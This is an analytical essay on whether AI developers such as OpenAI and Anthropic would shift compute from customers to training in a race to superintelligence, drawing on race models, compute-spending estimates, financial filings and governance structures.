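A developer rarely knows exactly how far ahead its rival is, and this uncertainty can keep it in a race that it would leave if it knew the size of the lead. In the worked example with a κ of 0.5, a developer that knows its rival is a year ahead can gain 1.1 points. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to be a year ahead or level, the expected gain is about 18 points, and a prize of 6 times the lost profit is enough to justify diverting computing power to training. Even a 10 percent chance that the rival is level raises the expected gain to over 4 points.

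Information can also lead teams in a close race to take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a capability level and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how bad losing is for a team on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

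For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if each knows both. When the teams know both, a leader gives up safety to stay in front if its rival is close behind, but has no need to if its margin is wide. For teams with low enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own, provided that capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

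Jensen and colleagues report a later result that points the other way. Emery-Xu and others found that revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. A race to superintelligence might be one of the exceptions, but it is hard to say how much giving up safety would affect its outcome. Neither model includes customers. If the same logic applied to them, a leader that could see a rival close behind would be the most likely to move chips from serving customers to training.

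Hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. Several heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether two companies could hold back without such an agreement. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop, and the safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can develop. Going beyond the safe level risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The companies race if this risk is low, and can sustain a shared safe pace if it is high enough. In between, either outcome is possible, depending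 on what each company expects the other to do.

They then supposed that a company's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys them, so it could speed up unseen. If the safe pace is half the maximum speed, speeding up for six hidden months would give the company a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. In the middle range of risk, companies keep to the shared pace only if the hidden period is short enough. Outside evaluators would shorten this period by reporting on a company's internal models. If a company withheld finished models to get ahead, the period would grow longer, which could set off a race.

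Development in this model has no direct cost, so a follower never gives up. When the two companies are pacing themselves, the leader waits while the follower develops at full speed to catch up. Patent races discourage followers because research costs money, and moving computing power from products to training has a similar cost. The model is therefore better evidence about how secrecy creates suspicion than about what a developer with many paying customers would do.

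Suspicion alone can be enough to start a race. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models companies that can each stop for good at any time but may face a rival that never stops. If each company thinks such a rival is likely enough, both race until disaster strikes, even when both would have preferred to stop together. Slow news can also keep companies racing, because one that stops may wait so long for its rival to notice and respond that stopping isn't worthwhile. Faster news can initially make things worse, because it tempts each company to let the other stop first.

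Applied to diversion, these results suggest that a developer might divert because it expected its rival to. In the worked example, a rival that secretly saved 3.4 months would cut the chance of winning to 15 percent for a developer that started level with it, at a κ of 0.5. Diverting in response would restore that chance to 50 percent. Diverting first would bring the same 35-point gain, so for developers that started level, believing that the rival has already diverted does not change the incentive.

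### More than one rival

In Gan's baseline, research shares rise steeply with the number of developers, partly because he divides a fixed total hazard among them. The more developers there are, the less each one takes account of the hazard it adds. If each developer's hazard instead stays the same as others join, research shares need not rise. With Gan's baseline values, the incentive the contest creates is then strongest with three developers and weakens as more join.

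In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed total of resources among the industry's firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect that reaching their goal will do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

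In that model, developers trade off safety against speed, and none of their resources are committed to customers. A developer under pressure might take resources from safety research first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition moves both human and AI labour from safety to capabilities. That would not be diversion from products, since customers would lose nothing. It also wouldn't free many chips if safety research had only the 5 percent that Gan assumes.

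More rivals could also increase diversion by leaving each developer with less profit to lose. At a κ of 0.075, saving 3.4 months gains 6.3 points for one of two level developers and 4.4 points for one of five. But if the five share the same total profit that two shared before, each has 60 percent less to lose. The prize needed to justify diversion then falls from about 16 to about 9 times what each of the original two stood to lose. If the extra competition also lowered prices, the prize needed would fall further.

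### Would the first developer take everything?

The case for diversion is strongest if superintelligence is a winner-take-all prize, meaning that it is very valuable and almost all of that value goes to whoever gets there first. But a very valuable technology can still reward several companies, and then the difference between arriving first and second could be modest.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner holds that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* quotes this claim and disputes the case for racing, arguing that international cooperation offers most of the benefits at much less risk. That is a reason for governments to prevent a race, but it does little to help a single developer that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway.

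A lead could last because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Differences in computing power could make catching up even harder. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and judged that clever methods probably could not compensate for a gap that large.

But AI developers have copied one another quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several others followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and rivals learn where to look just from hearing that something works.

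A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI thinks this may cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were enough to give smaller models much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

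Several-fold savings would not close a tenfold gap, but the leading developers are much closer to one another than that. Copying could remove most of the lead one of them has over another, if it were fast enough. Seven months would be too slow in Gan's model, where the second half of the capability scale takes about three months. Copying would have to speed up as well, which might happen if the followers also had strong AI researchers. The leader could slow copying by withholding its best model.

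If rivals do catch up, a lead of 3.4 months may be worth only what the developer can earn in that time, but that could still be enough to justify diverting computing power from products. Suppose the rival reaches superintelligence at month 18 and the two then share the market as they would have anyway. The developer that diverted has given up 18 months of ordinary profit for 3.4 months as the only seller of superintelligence. It comes out ahead if its monthly profit during the lead is more than about 5.3 times the ordinary level. AI that surpasses the best experts at nearly everything might well earn that much, if the developer had enough chips to serve the demand. But selling it would let rivals learn from its answers, so the developer would have to choose between earning from its lead and protecting it.

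## How developers divide their compute now

Gan assumed that half of a developer's compute goes to capability research. Real developers don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders estimate it from leaked accounts, stock market filings and electricity figures. Most of these estimates show how developers divide their spending, which can differ from how they divide their chips.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

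Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research, including training, and about $2 billion to inference. The estimate comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading the research compute cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that it was two years, so it doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI spent in 2024. Assuming three years instead would raise research's share of the total only from 74 to 77 percent.

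Other uncertainties matter slightly more. The documents included a forecast for the last quarter, and they probably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a report that inference and hosting cost $2.4 billion in 2024. That figure would lower research's share to about 68 percent.

In 2025, research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell to about half. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, and Epoch AI estimates that around $8 billion of it went to research. Sevilla and colleagues separately estimated that inference cost about $8.8 billion, based on revenue of about $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33 percent. The two estimates add up to slightly more than the reported total, which gives some idea of how accurate these figures are.

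For Anthropic, Gan cites an Epoch AI estimate that research took about 60 percent of compute spending in 2025. He also uses the financial statements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before listing its shares. From these he calculates that paying customers took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62 percent and then at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan does not list the accounting lines behind his upper limit on spending for customers, so it is hard to check.

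Besides research, "everything else" includes model development, the staff's own use of the models, and use by free users, who are customers too. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference for all users in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it for paying users and the rest for free users, according to a report that Sevilla and colleagues cite. By Gan's method, about 28 percent of OpenAI's compute spending went to paying customers and 72 percent to everything else, but only about half of the total went to research.

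If free users made up the same proportion of Anthropic's inference, 40 to 50 percent, they would have used 18 to 27 percent of its compute in the first half of 2026. That would leave only 46 to 55 percent for research and internal use. This is probably an extreme case, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. If research took 60 percent in 2025 and paying customers took the maximum of 38 percent, only 2 percent was left for free users. For the 60 percent figure to hold, either Anthropic had few free users or its paying customers used well under 38 percent. Gan acknowledges that free and internal use could put Anthropic's true research share below 64 percent, the level above which one of his policy conclusions changes.

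Even developers find it hard to break down their internal compute use. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying it plans and assesses its single pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute, using best-effort labels for a single week.

| | Compute spending | Research | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|
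| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about 74% | at most 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $16 billion | about half | about 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about $7 billion | about 60% | at most 38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | unknown | at most 27% |

The larger the share of its compute a developer already uses for research, the less it can gain by diverting the rest. OpenAI could have doubled its research compute in 2025 by cutting off all its users. Over six months in early 2026, Anthropic could have increased the compute for its other uses by at most 37 percent by cutting off all its paying customers. It would have lost all its revenue for those months, which was $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving those customers took at most $2.4 billion of compute.

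### How much research compute goes to final training runs

A developer that wants a larger training run could draw on its other research compute before taking chips from customers. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched this spending to the models each company released about a quarter later. They estimated how many calculations each model's training needed, how many chip-hours those would take at realistic speeds, and what the hours would cost at $1.50 to $3 each. Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's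 video models, the share drops to about 12 percent, but this is too low because the research spending still includes work on video.

Most of OpenAI's spending on final training runs went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of nearly $400 million, out of about $480 million for all the final runs.

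OpenAI could therefore have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting its other research spending by about a ninth. Taking the same sum from inference would have cut inference spending by more than a quarter. The cut to experiments might need to be somewhat deeper, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

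Yearly totals also don't show that a single training run needs all its chips at once. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s to nearly 400,000 during 2024, so the GPT-4.5 run may have occupied between a tenth and half of the fleet while it lasted. A run twice that size could have stopped most other research for several months. A developer that had already settled on its methods might accept this, but one that was still looking for them would be giving up the experiments most likely to help. The pressure to take chips from customers would come mainly from wanting to do the larger run and continue those experiments at the same time.

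Developers behind the leaders may need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders what works. Denain and Wu therefore expected them to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai, which is also well behind OpenAI, does not.

### The size of each fleet

The same share of compute means very different amounts of research at different companies. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, which measure AI chips' speed relative to one Nvidia H100.

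| Developer | Best estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia was selling them. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, was close to the first, at 1.64 million chips.

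The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it depends mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters as much power as OpenAI, yet Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42 percent of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and that its chips from Amazon and Google may be cheaper.

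If OpenAI and Anthropic each divided their chips the way they divided their spending, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents in research at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had about 710,000. OpenAI probably had more research compute even though it gave research a smaller share, but the ranges of the two estimates overlap too much to be sure.

Even estimating how much compute Google DeepMind uses takes a good deal of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute serves Google Cloud, whose customers include companies that rent chips, such as Anthropic, and businesses that use DeepMind's Gemini models. The other half includes compute for DeepMind's research, Gemini's consumer products, and advertising and search systems. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind used between a third and two thirds of Google's total.

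DeepMind's split of compute between research and products is even less clear. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would be nearly 90 percent of Epoch AI's figure for DeepMind's total compute. Epoch AI used Alphabet's research costs to make a rough estimate of about a million H100-equivalents for research, or just over 60 percent of that total.

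Meta's AI lab also shares chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the lab uses between a third and four fifths of the working chips Meta owns. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but later that year it began hiring heavily for the lab and promised it industry-leading amounts of compute. If Google or Meta moved chips from advertising to training, no published figure would show it.

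SpaceXAI's fleet is the easiest to count because most of it was in two well-known data centres in Memphis, but nobody has published how SpaceXAI divides it between research and serving users. The total is also out of date. Anthropic now rents Colossus 1, which held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or nearly half of what SpaceXAI had been using. SpaceXAI also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

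All five fleets have probably changed a lot since then. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

### Why the shares moved

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell in a year when its competitors were catching up. If competition had been moving compute from products to research, that share should have risen or at least held steady.

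Growth in demand explains the fall in research's share well. OpenAI's revenue rose about 3.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. Inference spending rose 3.7-fold if the 2024 figure was $2.4 billion, and nearly fivefold if it was $1.8 billion. Running a given model became cheaper over this period, but OpenAI evidently spent the savings on serving more users and heavier use. The end of the unusually large GPT-4.5 training run explains very little of the fall, because without that run research's share in 2024 would still have been 72 percent instead of 74.

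While serving these users, OpenAI still increased its research spending by about 60 percent, and the number of chips used for research roughly tripled if chips were divided in the same proportions as spending. The fall in research's share is evidence against a large shift of computing power from products to research at OpenAI in 2025. But OpenAI could raise so much money that it had little need to choose between the two, so the fall is weak evidence about what the company would do if it believed a rival was a few months from superintelligence and it couldn't get more chips in time.

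At Anthropic, compute appears to have moved the other way, away from paying customers. The share used for everything else was at least 62 percent in the first period and at least 73 percent in the second. Because these figures are minimums, the actual split may not have changed. Both would be correct if paying customers took 27 percent in each period.

Rising demand on its own would have raised the share of compute serving customers, so it cannot be the reason. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Over the first half of the year, its revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute spending was less than 4 times as high.

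Anthropic managed this by earning far more from each dollar of compute. In 2025 its reported revenue was about $4.5 billion, and its paying customers used at most about $2.6 billion of compute, so each dollar of compute brought in at least $1.70. In the first half of 2026 it brought in at least $6.70. If the figure had stayed at $1.70, serving the customers of early 2026 would have cost more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. Cheaper inference probably accounts for part of the improvement. Higher prices, a shift towards customers who pay more and fuller use of the chips would also raise the figure, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

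So the customers' share could fall even as they received more service. Spending on their compute may have nearly doubled from its average pace in 2025, while spending on everything else about tripled. Lower costs let Anthropic afford this split, but they don't explain why it chose it, since it could have used the savings to serve customers who wanted more than it could supply.

Some of the increase may have gone to AI agents working for Anthropic's own staff. To account for the whole change, free and internal use would have had to take about $1 billion more in those six months than it would have at its 2025 share. That is plausible, since Anthropic's engineers rely heavily on its models and such use can grow fast. Cunningham and colleagues quoted a hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding. Anthropic has given no comparable figure. Agents that write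 code for experiments are doing research, so the compute they use would still count as extra research.

Anthropic's behavior would also fit a race. If it believes it must achieve recursive self-improvement or lose, as Mowshowitz reads the filing, it would protect its research even when customers were waiting. But it would have behaved in much the same way if it simply expected better models to earn more.

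Real shares near 50 percent also don't support the theory that developers are racing, because Gan built that figure into his racing model. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, no value of the contest sensitivity would produce that figure.

### Does Anthropic value research above revenue?

Gan goes further, inferring from the filing that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. Demand has exceeded the company's capacity, and it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". If Gan is right, Anthropic must value using a unit of compute for research more than the revenue it would earn by selling that unit to customers.

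The reasoning is sound for a company that can move chips between the two uses and has a buyer waiting at the current price. If Anthropic's waiting buyers would have paid as much as its existing ones, it was passing up at least $6.70 of revenue for every dollar of compute it kept in research in early 2026, which would mean it valued research very highly.

Anthropic may have passed up much less revenue than that. Many customers pay a fixed subscription, so loosening their usage limits brings in no extra money straight away. Anthropic could also have to lower its prices to sell more. Gan cites estimates that when the price of using language models falls by 1 percent, use rises by only slightly more than 1 percent, so revenue hardly changes. If use rose by 1.1 percent, an extra dollar of compute would add only about 60 cents of revenue, even if average revenue were $6.70 per dollar of compute.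 A company could then keep that compute in research without valuing the research very highly. One developer's customers probably respond more strongly to price than the whole market does, since they can switch to a competitor, and their response may be stronger still over a longer period.

Some of the compute used for research may also have been unsuitable for serving customers, and stopping a half-finished experiment wastes the compute it has already used. Developers also commit to buying chips years ahead, so deliveries do not exactly match customer demand when they arrive.

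Anthropic's purchases are better evidence that compute was scarce. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.72 in the third. According to Sacra, the company blamed the resulting fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost compute obtained on short terms. It presumably paid extra because it expected more chips to be worth the price, but it could have wanted them for customers, for research or for both. A company that cared only about research could have taken chips from its customers instead of paying a premium for new ones.

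So Gan is probably right about which value is larger, but the size of the gap is unknown. His conclusion also combines several motives. He notes that the value Anthropic places on research includes staying ahead of rivals, which may only mean keeping its customers. OpenAI's GPT-5 shows why keeping customers could alone justify a great deal of research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it released the model. Over the next four months, while GPT-5 was its leading model, all its products earned a gross profit of about $2 billion. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it. A developer whose models go out of date that quickly has to keep a large share of its compute in research to have products it can sell.

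If Anthropic had always intended to use most of its new chips for research, a high research share would not mean it had diverted compute from products. Spending shares don't show what the company had planned or what its managers believed about their rivals.

Annual figures are also too coarse to show a short diversion. If a developer moved a fifth of its compute from customers to research for two months, research's share for the year would rise by only about 3 percentage points. OpenAI's research share for 2024 varies by more than that depending on which of the two reported figures for inference is used.

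## Revenue, contracts and ownership as limits on diversion

A developer that moves chips from products to training still has to pay for them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips with money from customers and investors. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025. A year later compute cost only 55 percent of revenue, so customers were paying for the research chips as well as the chips that served them.

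Diversion would cut off some of this money. A developer might gain a few months of research and then be unable to afford the larger fleet it needed next.

### How fast revenue would fall

Anthropic would lose most of its income almost as soon as it stopped serving customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of these customers can spend less or leave with little or no notice.

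Anthropic's own promises to these businesses would do little to prevent diversion. At the end of June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of undelivered services, less than two months of sales at the following quarter's rate. Anthropic could owe refunds or damages if it failed to deliver them, but most of its sales involve no such long-term commitment. That may change, because it now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend. Such deals make revenue steadier and presumably make it harder to turn customers away.

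A developer could start by limiting service to the customers who bring in the least money per chip. Revenue would then fall more slowly than the compute serving customers. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*), so it would probably protect them for as long as it could.

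Customers also leave when a product disappoints them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was poorly received in the autumn of 2026, and the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, much the same as two months earlier. Reports cited in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) put this roughly 20 percent below target. A developer that let its service deteriorate could therefore expect its sales to suffer within a quarter.

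Falling sales would first threaten the chips a developer rents short-term. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. That was about half of its compute spending, but it paid for less than half of its chips because short-term compute costs significantly more. If sales fell, Anthropic would soon have to decide whether to renew these rentals. It might also lose chips it wanted to keep, since SpaceX can end its rental agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

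### How long Anthropic could pay for its compute

Anthropic has enough money to survive a sharp fall in sales for a long time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In November, Anthropic (2026) reported receiving $91.6 billion from its public offering and about $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to chip and cloud companies, before fees. These amounts total about $264 billion.

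The filings also give a schedule of bills. Anthropic has purchase and lease obligations of $70.7 billion for the twelve months after 30 September and $451.6 billion up to the end of 2030, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The calculation below uses these figures and makes the following assumptions:

- Anthropic pays the $70.7 billion evenly over the first twelve months and the remaining $380.9 billion evenly over the next 39. Its monthly bill therefore rises from $5.9 billion to $9.8 billion.
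- Other costs stay at $5.6 billion a quarter. This is the third quarter's operating expenses of $17.5 billion, minus $9.9 billion for compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges. It still includes staff pay in the form of shares, so it is somewhat too high.
- Sales fall at once from their third-quarter level of $17.0 billion and stay at the new level.
- Anthropic sells no more shares, cancels no contracts and borrows nothing beyond its existing credit line.
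- The clock starts on 1 October 2026, with the money from November already in the bank.

| Sales after the fall | Money used in the first year | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $25 billion | until about the end of 2030 |
| Down by half | $59 billion | 35 months |
| Down by 80 percent | $80 billion | 30 months |
| None | $93 billion | 27 months |
| None, while compute spending doubles every six months | $124 billion | 18 months |

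In Gan's model, a developer that moved all its customers' compute to research reached superintelligence in 14.6 months. Anthropic could go that long without sales, pay all its bills and still have about $141 billion. If it had not reached superintelligence by then, it would have about a year to win back its customers before the money ran out.

A milder diversion would be much cheaper. Losing half its sales for six months would cost Anthropic about $17 billion, or roughly 6 percent of its money.

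Revenue begins to matter in the last row of the table. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and Anthropic's existing contracts might not provide that much growth. If its spending grew at that pace from the third quarter's $9.9 billion, it would spend about $101 billion on compute in the first year, some $30 billion more than its obligations for that year. A second year would cost about $400 billion, more than all the money it has. Cheaper chips would reduce these sums, but a developer without customers could probably keep up with a fast-growing rival for only a year or two.

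The estimate that Anthropic's money would last 27 months with no sales relies on some generous assumptions. Banks might withdraw the credit line if sales collapsed. Mowshowitz put the company's cash on hand at $131 billion in October, which suggests that the line makes up around $15 billion of the total. The schedule of obligations may also leave out the SpaceX rental, because Anthropic can cancel it. Fried says the rental could reach $3.1 billion a month. Without the credit line and with the full SpaceX bill, the money would last about 20 months.

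Anthropic would run out of money by about the end of 2030 even if its sales held steady, because it has signed contracts that it can pay for only if it grows. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told investors in a passage that Kahn quotes. A developer that diverted compute to training would have to start growing again afterwards, because returning to its old level of sales would not be enough.

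### Purchase commitments, leases and debt

Anthropic must pay for most of its contracted compute even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum commitments on these terms are $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, but if it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) adds that neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom-related equipment leases, then worth $161.2 billion, except in a default.

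These commitments can make diversion easier at first. Anthropic pays the same for a chip whether it uses the chip for customers or for research. Its suppliers have promised it chips for years ahead, and a few months of poor sales would not cancel those orders. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

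Anthropic may even have left itself room for a fall in revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company planned its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expected. If it still plans this way, it could pay for its chips even if revenue fell from the expected level to that low level. But its commitments have since grown, from at least $518 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters described in September to $900.9 billion in November.

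Debt would become a problem if Anthropic missed payments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic to use. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and Anthropic could lose the chips during a race. Anthropic has $264 billion available, so it would be unlikely to default during a diversion of a few months.

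Lenders could react sooner by refusing to finance the next set of chips, or by charging more. They charged 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion of the debt that Broadcom does not support, and 5.75 percent on $24 billion that it does. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost about $660 million more a year, which is small beside Anthropic's other bills. A refusal would do more damage, but investors have been willing to lend well ahead of sales. They arranged much of this financing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. They expected growth, though, and might be less patient with a company whose sales were shrinking.

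### Compute that cloud partners run

A developer may be unable to move chips that its cloud partners run from products to training. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 to 25 percent of Anthropic's inference revenue in 2025 came from models run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That share may have grown since, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three companies' marketplaces. But some customers may have used the marketplaces only to pay their bills, so the partners did not necessarily run half of the compute.

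This limit applies from the first day. If Anthropic could move only half of the compute that serves its customers, diversion would save about 2 months in Gan's baseline instead of 3.4. But the partners could keep selling Anthropic's models while it moved its own chips to research. If they provided half of its revenue, Anthropic could cut off all its direct customers and still have enough money for nearly three years, as in the second row of the table.

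Microsoft, by contrast, has paid OpenAI no share of its revenue from running OpenAI's models since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. A business that lost its service from OpenAI could switch to the same model at Microsoft, and OpenAI would earn nothing from that use.

Anthropic is trying to get more control over its compute. Forlini reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres, and it expects this dedicated capacity to replace some of its expensive short-term rentals. Anthropic could then move more of its chips between serving customers and research.

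### Who could object at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders could not vote to stop a diversion. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and the shares Anthropic sold privately to its suppliers carry no votes. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

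The Trust might also object that an all-out race breaches Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Some of the trustees have expertise in AI safety. They might still accept a race if they thought a less careful rival would otherwise win. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. The founders would therefore be best placed to stop a diversion, although they are also the people most likely to propose it.

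Shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. They would learn of a fall in sales from its quarterly accounts. Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, about five weeks after the quarter ended, so a diversion that began on the first day of a quarter might run for four months before the accounts showed it. Customers who lost service would complain much earlier, but slower growth might go unnoticed until the results were published.

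Many shareholders might approve of moving computing power to training. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, which suggests that shareholders are buying a chance at superintelligence as well as a software business. In an amended filing that Rijo quotes, Anthropic also told them that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. If the company announced that it was moving chips to research because the goal was close, its share price might well rise.

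The announcement would also alert Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic kept the reason secret, investors would see only falling sales and could easily conclude that its products were failing. A listed company that wanted to divert compute on a large scale would have to choose between these risks within a few months.

### OpenAI's freedom and its need for revenue

OpenAI put off its public offering partly to avoid pressure from shareholders. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Altman was talking about safety, including possible pauses in development, but the same freedom would let OpenAI give up sales to speed up its research.

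Less than three months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to concentrate on revenue. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to his memo, "time-discounted revenue", the present value of the revenue OpenAI expects to earn, would replace weekly users as the company's main measure. Staff were to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and most projects were to aim for results within about six months. Brockman added that greater efficiency would let OpenAI use more of its compute to earn revenue, which is the opposite of diverting it from products to training.

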